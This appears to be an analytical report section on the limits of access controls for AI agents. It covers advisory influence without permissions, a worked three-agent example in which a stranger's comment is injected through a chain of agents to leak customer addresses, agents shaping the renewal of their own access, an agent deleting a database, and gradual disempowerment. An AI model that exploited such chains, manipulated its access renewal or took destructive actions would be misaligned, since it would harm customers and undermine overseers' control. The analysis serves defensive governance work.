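Neither people nor software will write rules that cover every case, so some actions should be delayed even when a rule allows them. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives a person about 19,000 times as long to react as the agent took to delete the database. The delay causes little inconvenience, because few people need deleted data to be gone at once. It would be much more disruptive for payments or urgent repairs, and it can't help once an agent has sent confidential data to a stranger.

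## Which kinds of accumulated power can these tools not take back?

Access reviews, just-in-time access and credential expiry all work by limiting permissions, so they can't take back power that an agent has gained without any permission of its own. They may also fail to remove a permission if the company keeps renewing it because it can no longer do without the agent.

The build-up of privileges is a kind of ratchet, a process in which gains persist and losses are rare. The argument that clean-up tools stop this ratchet for AI agents rests on five premises:

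1. Whatever power agents gain shows up in the records as grants.
2. The tools cover all of those grants.
3. The tools remove access at least as fast as agents gain it.
4. Agents don't influence the decision to renew their access.
5. The organisation is willing to bear the cost of removing access.

If all five premises are true, agents can't keep gaining power. Human reviewers are too slow to satisfy the premise about speed, but automatic expiry could. The other four can fail for reasons unrelated to speed.

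### Influence without a permission

An agent that only gives advice can gain influence while its permissions stay the same. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. A company may check before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but the system's influence also depends on how much users come to trust it, and its own answers shape that trust.

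Suppose a purchasing agent can read suppliers' prices and recommend orders but can't place them. In the first month, the manager checks every recommendation. A year later, she checks one in 20 and approves the rest unread. An auditor would find the same read-only permission both times, but the agent now effectively decides 95% of the orders. Deleting its sandbox and memory wouldn't change that, because the manager would still trust it.

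*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If the humans in those teams mostly defer to the AI, the teams' work may express different values from work that people do alone, but the teams may still win because they are more efficient. Access records would show only human employees using their own accounts.

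Defenders of access controls can reply that most harmful actions still require a credential. The agent at PocketOS needed a token to delete the database, and the thieves who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed one from Drift. An agent that talks the accounts clerk into paying a false invoice is limited by her permissions, even if nobody notices how much she relies on the agent. If she may approve at most $5,000 without a colleague's signature, the agent can obtain no more than that through her on one invoice.

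This is a good argument, and it implies that companies should review the access of people who take advice from agents as carefully as the agents' own access. But the limit applies to each person separately. If one agent advises 200 clerks who all trust it, it could steer $1 million through one invoice per clerk without any clerk exceeding her limit. Some harm also comes from decisions that people are authorized to make, such as whom to hire or which security flaw to fix first.

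### Agents that approve access or combine it

A company can have a complete list of an agent's permissions and still misjudge its power. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* identifies two ways this can happen. An agent that approves other agents' access may look harmless because it has no access to sensitive data itself. And several agents with modest permissions may together be able to do something that the company wouldn't allow any of them to do alone.

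Both gaps appear in the following example. A company forbids any agent to combine text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to send information out. It runs three agents:

| Agent | Own permissions | Forbidden parts it holds | Forbidden parts it can reach, including through other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback agent | Read public comments, write tickets | Strangers' text | All three |
| Access agent | Read tickets, approve access to customer records, write tasks for the publishing agent | None | Sensitive data, a way out |
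| Publishing agent | Read its tasks, read customer records once approved, post on the company's status page | Sensitive data, a way out | Sensitive data, a way out |

A stranger posts a comment saying that the status page must list the addresses of all customers affected by an outage. The feedback agent turns the comment into a ticket. The access agent mistakes the ticket for a genuine request and approves ten minutes of access to the customer records. It then writes a task for the publishing agent, which posts the addresses.

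The leak happened even though no agent broke the rule and the access expired on time. Parkinson and colleagues' session rule wouldn't have stopped the leak either, because it doesn't track information once it passes between unrelated agents.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* offers a way to find such chains in advance. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. If F, A and P are the actions of the feedback, access and publishing agents, then

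effective autonomy of the feedback agent = F ∪ A ∪ P,

effective autonomy of the access agent = A ∪ P, and

effective autonomy of the publishing agent = P.

The least sensitive-looking agents therefore have the longest reach. The method also measures how far apart an agent's actions are within the company. It arranges the company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1 and departments at depth 2. The distance between two actions on different systems is

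m × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both systems and m rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. If m is 1.75, two actions in the same department are 0.055 apart, and two in different departments of the same division are 0.22 apart.

The paper's example shows why a limit on each agent isn't enough. One agent requests the release of a resource and writes the evidence for its request, and a second agent reads that evidence and decides. Neither agent's effective autonomy spans a distance of more than 0.22, well within the limit of 0.5. The method still flags the pair, because the requesting agent can influence the agent that grants access.

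These gaps are a reason to extend access control to the connections between agents. In the three-agent example, the company could keep every agent and cut one link, for instance by requiring a person to approve any use of customer records on a public page. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* calls least privilege necessary and presents its method as an addition to it.

However, the method may flag too much to be practical. It treats any two agents that exchange messages as able to influence each other, even if one only hands out tasks. Suppose 100 agents exchange messages with one coordinator, and the company's policy treats all those links as significant. Every agent's effective autonomy then includes the permissions of all the others, which doesn't help anyone decide which agent to restrict. The paper leaves the precision of its results to future work. Its model also leaves out time, so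 it can't show how much safer ten minutes of access would be than standing access.

### Grants that the tools miss

The tools also miss some ordinary grants of access, such as the privileged accounts at USCIS and any account an agent creates outside its sandbox. A register of approved agents helps with a company's own systems, but less with what its agents set up on other companies' systems.

Least privilege is the first of ten principles for managing agents in a companion report to an international consensus document. The report adds that an agent's capabilities must change as its task does. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, universities and governments, worked on the consensus document, which followed a conference in Singapore in May 2026.

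The report recommends that developers tie permissions to the task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and build in checks that run before an agent uses a tool. It recommends that companies deploying agents decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and that cloud providers supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

The evidence for these recommendations is mostly that many organisations agree with them. The report cites official bodies in Singapore, China and the United States that recommend least privilege, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon that recommend it or have built it into products. Its section on least privilege gives no figures for how much excess access or harm these measures prevent. The agreement is also less independent than it looks, because Singapore's media and technology regulator helped to write the report, and its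 guidance is the first that the section cites.

The contributors describe their findings as exploratory and list several gaps. One that matters a great deal for the build-up of access is how to retire agents, including how to revoke their credentials and shut down any sub-agents they started. The report does treat failures that arise between agents as a separate problem, which controls on single agents can't fully solve.

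### Agents that affect their own renewal

An agent can influence whether its access is renewed without scheming. If reviewers see when an agent last used each permission, an agent that checks a database every morning will appear to need that access, even if nobody reads the result. Under elastic least privilege, repeated requests can also make access appear necessary. The purchasing manager might ask her agent what would go wrong without its access, because nobody else knows the work as well.

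A company can prevent the most direct influence by basing renewals on records that agents can't edit, such as a list of open projects. It can also give the decision to someone who doesn't work with the agent. This protection weakens if that person has to rely on the agent's account of its work, or if the reviewer is another AI system that reads what the agent has written.

### Access that a company can't afford to remove

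Dependence is the hardest case, because the tools in this report remove access that nobody needs. Once a company relies on an agent to pay refunds, the agent needs access to the payment system, and even a perfectly informed reviewer would let it keep that access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and technical ability to stop a system but find it increasingly hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative.

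Suppose ten clerks paid refunds before the agent took over, and each week without a working refund process costs the company $20,000. In the first year, the clerks still work elsewhere in the company and could take over again within two weeks, so removing the agent would cost $40,000. Five years later, the clerks have left. Hiring and training new ones would take 26 weeks, so removing the agent would cost $520,000.

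Suppose the agent's access exposes the company to an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Leaving wages aside, the company would recover the cost of removing the agent within five months if it did so in the first year, but would need more than five years if it removed the agent five years later. The risk is the same, but a manager who plans one year ahead would now keep the agent.

The company can still narrow the agent's access. An agent that pays refunds may need permission to send a customer up to $200, but not to raise that limit. The argument that credentials limit harm is strongest here, because a company that can't do without an agent can at least cap the losses the agent could cause. However, narrower access doesn't make the company less dependent on the agent.

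*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. People influence economies and states by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that these systems also serve people because they need human work and thought. Workers have received around 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would have less money to spend and states would depend less on their taxes, even if no AI system sought power. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens.

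Two of the mechanisms they describe discourage companies from removing an agent's access. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose out to competitors that don't, so each has a reason to keep its agents running even if all would prefer more oversight. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. New refund clerks may therefore never learn the job, and the human alternative may disappear before the agent can do all of the work.

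Critics doubt that this process would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that humans would still own the capital and so receive the income from AI's work. People who run governments and AI companies would keep their formal powers, and honest AI advisers could warn them of danger. The author finds it more plausible that a few people would gain extreme power than that everyone would lose it. If AI systems reliably served human interests, handing decisions to them could even be an improvement. The notes also argue that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, with a better understanding of it and more capable AI to help them.

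Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened by a technology can organise against it, and the resulting conflict may slow or reverse its spread. But Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms that could shape the outcome, and lock-in would make reversal harder.

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Their argument is theoretical, and neither they nor their critics measure how strong these forces are. The refund example suggests a weakness in the advice to respond later. The company could have removed the agent most cheaply in the first year, when it had the least experience of what might go wrong. Owners who waited would face the same higher cost as any other manager,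 even if they kept their formal powers.

Companies can reduce that cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. A company could, for example, turn the refund agent off for one day each quarter and have people do the work. This would take four of about 250 working days a year, or 1.6%, and would show whether anyone still knew how to pay a refund. But a competitor could save that time by skipping the exercise, so companies under pressure may drop it unless customers, insurers or regulators insist on it.
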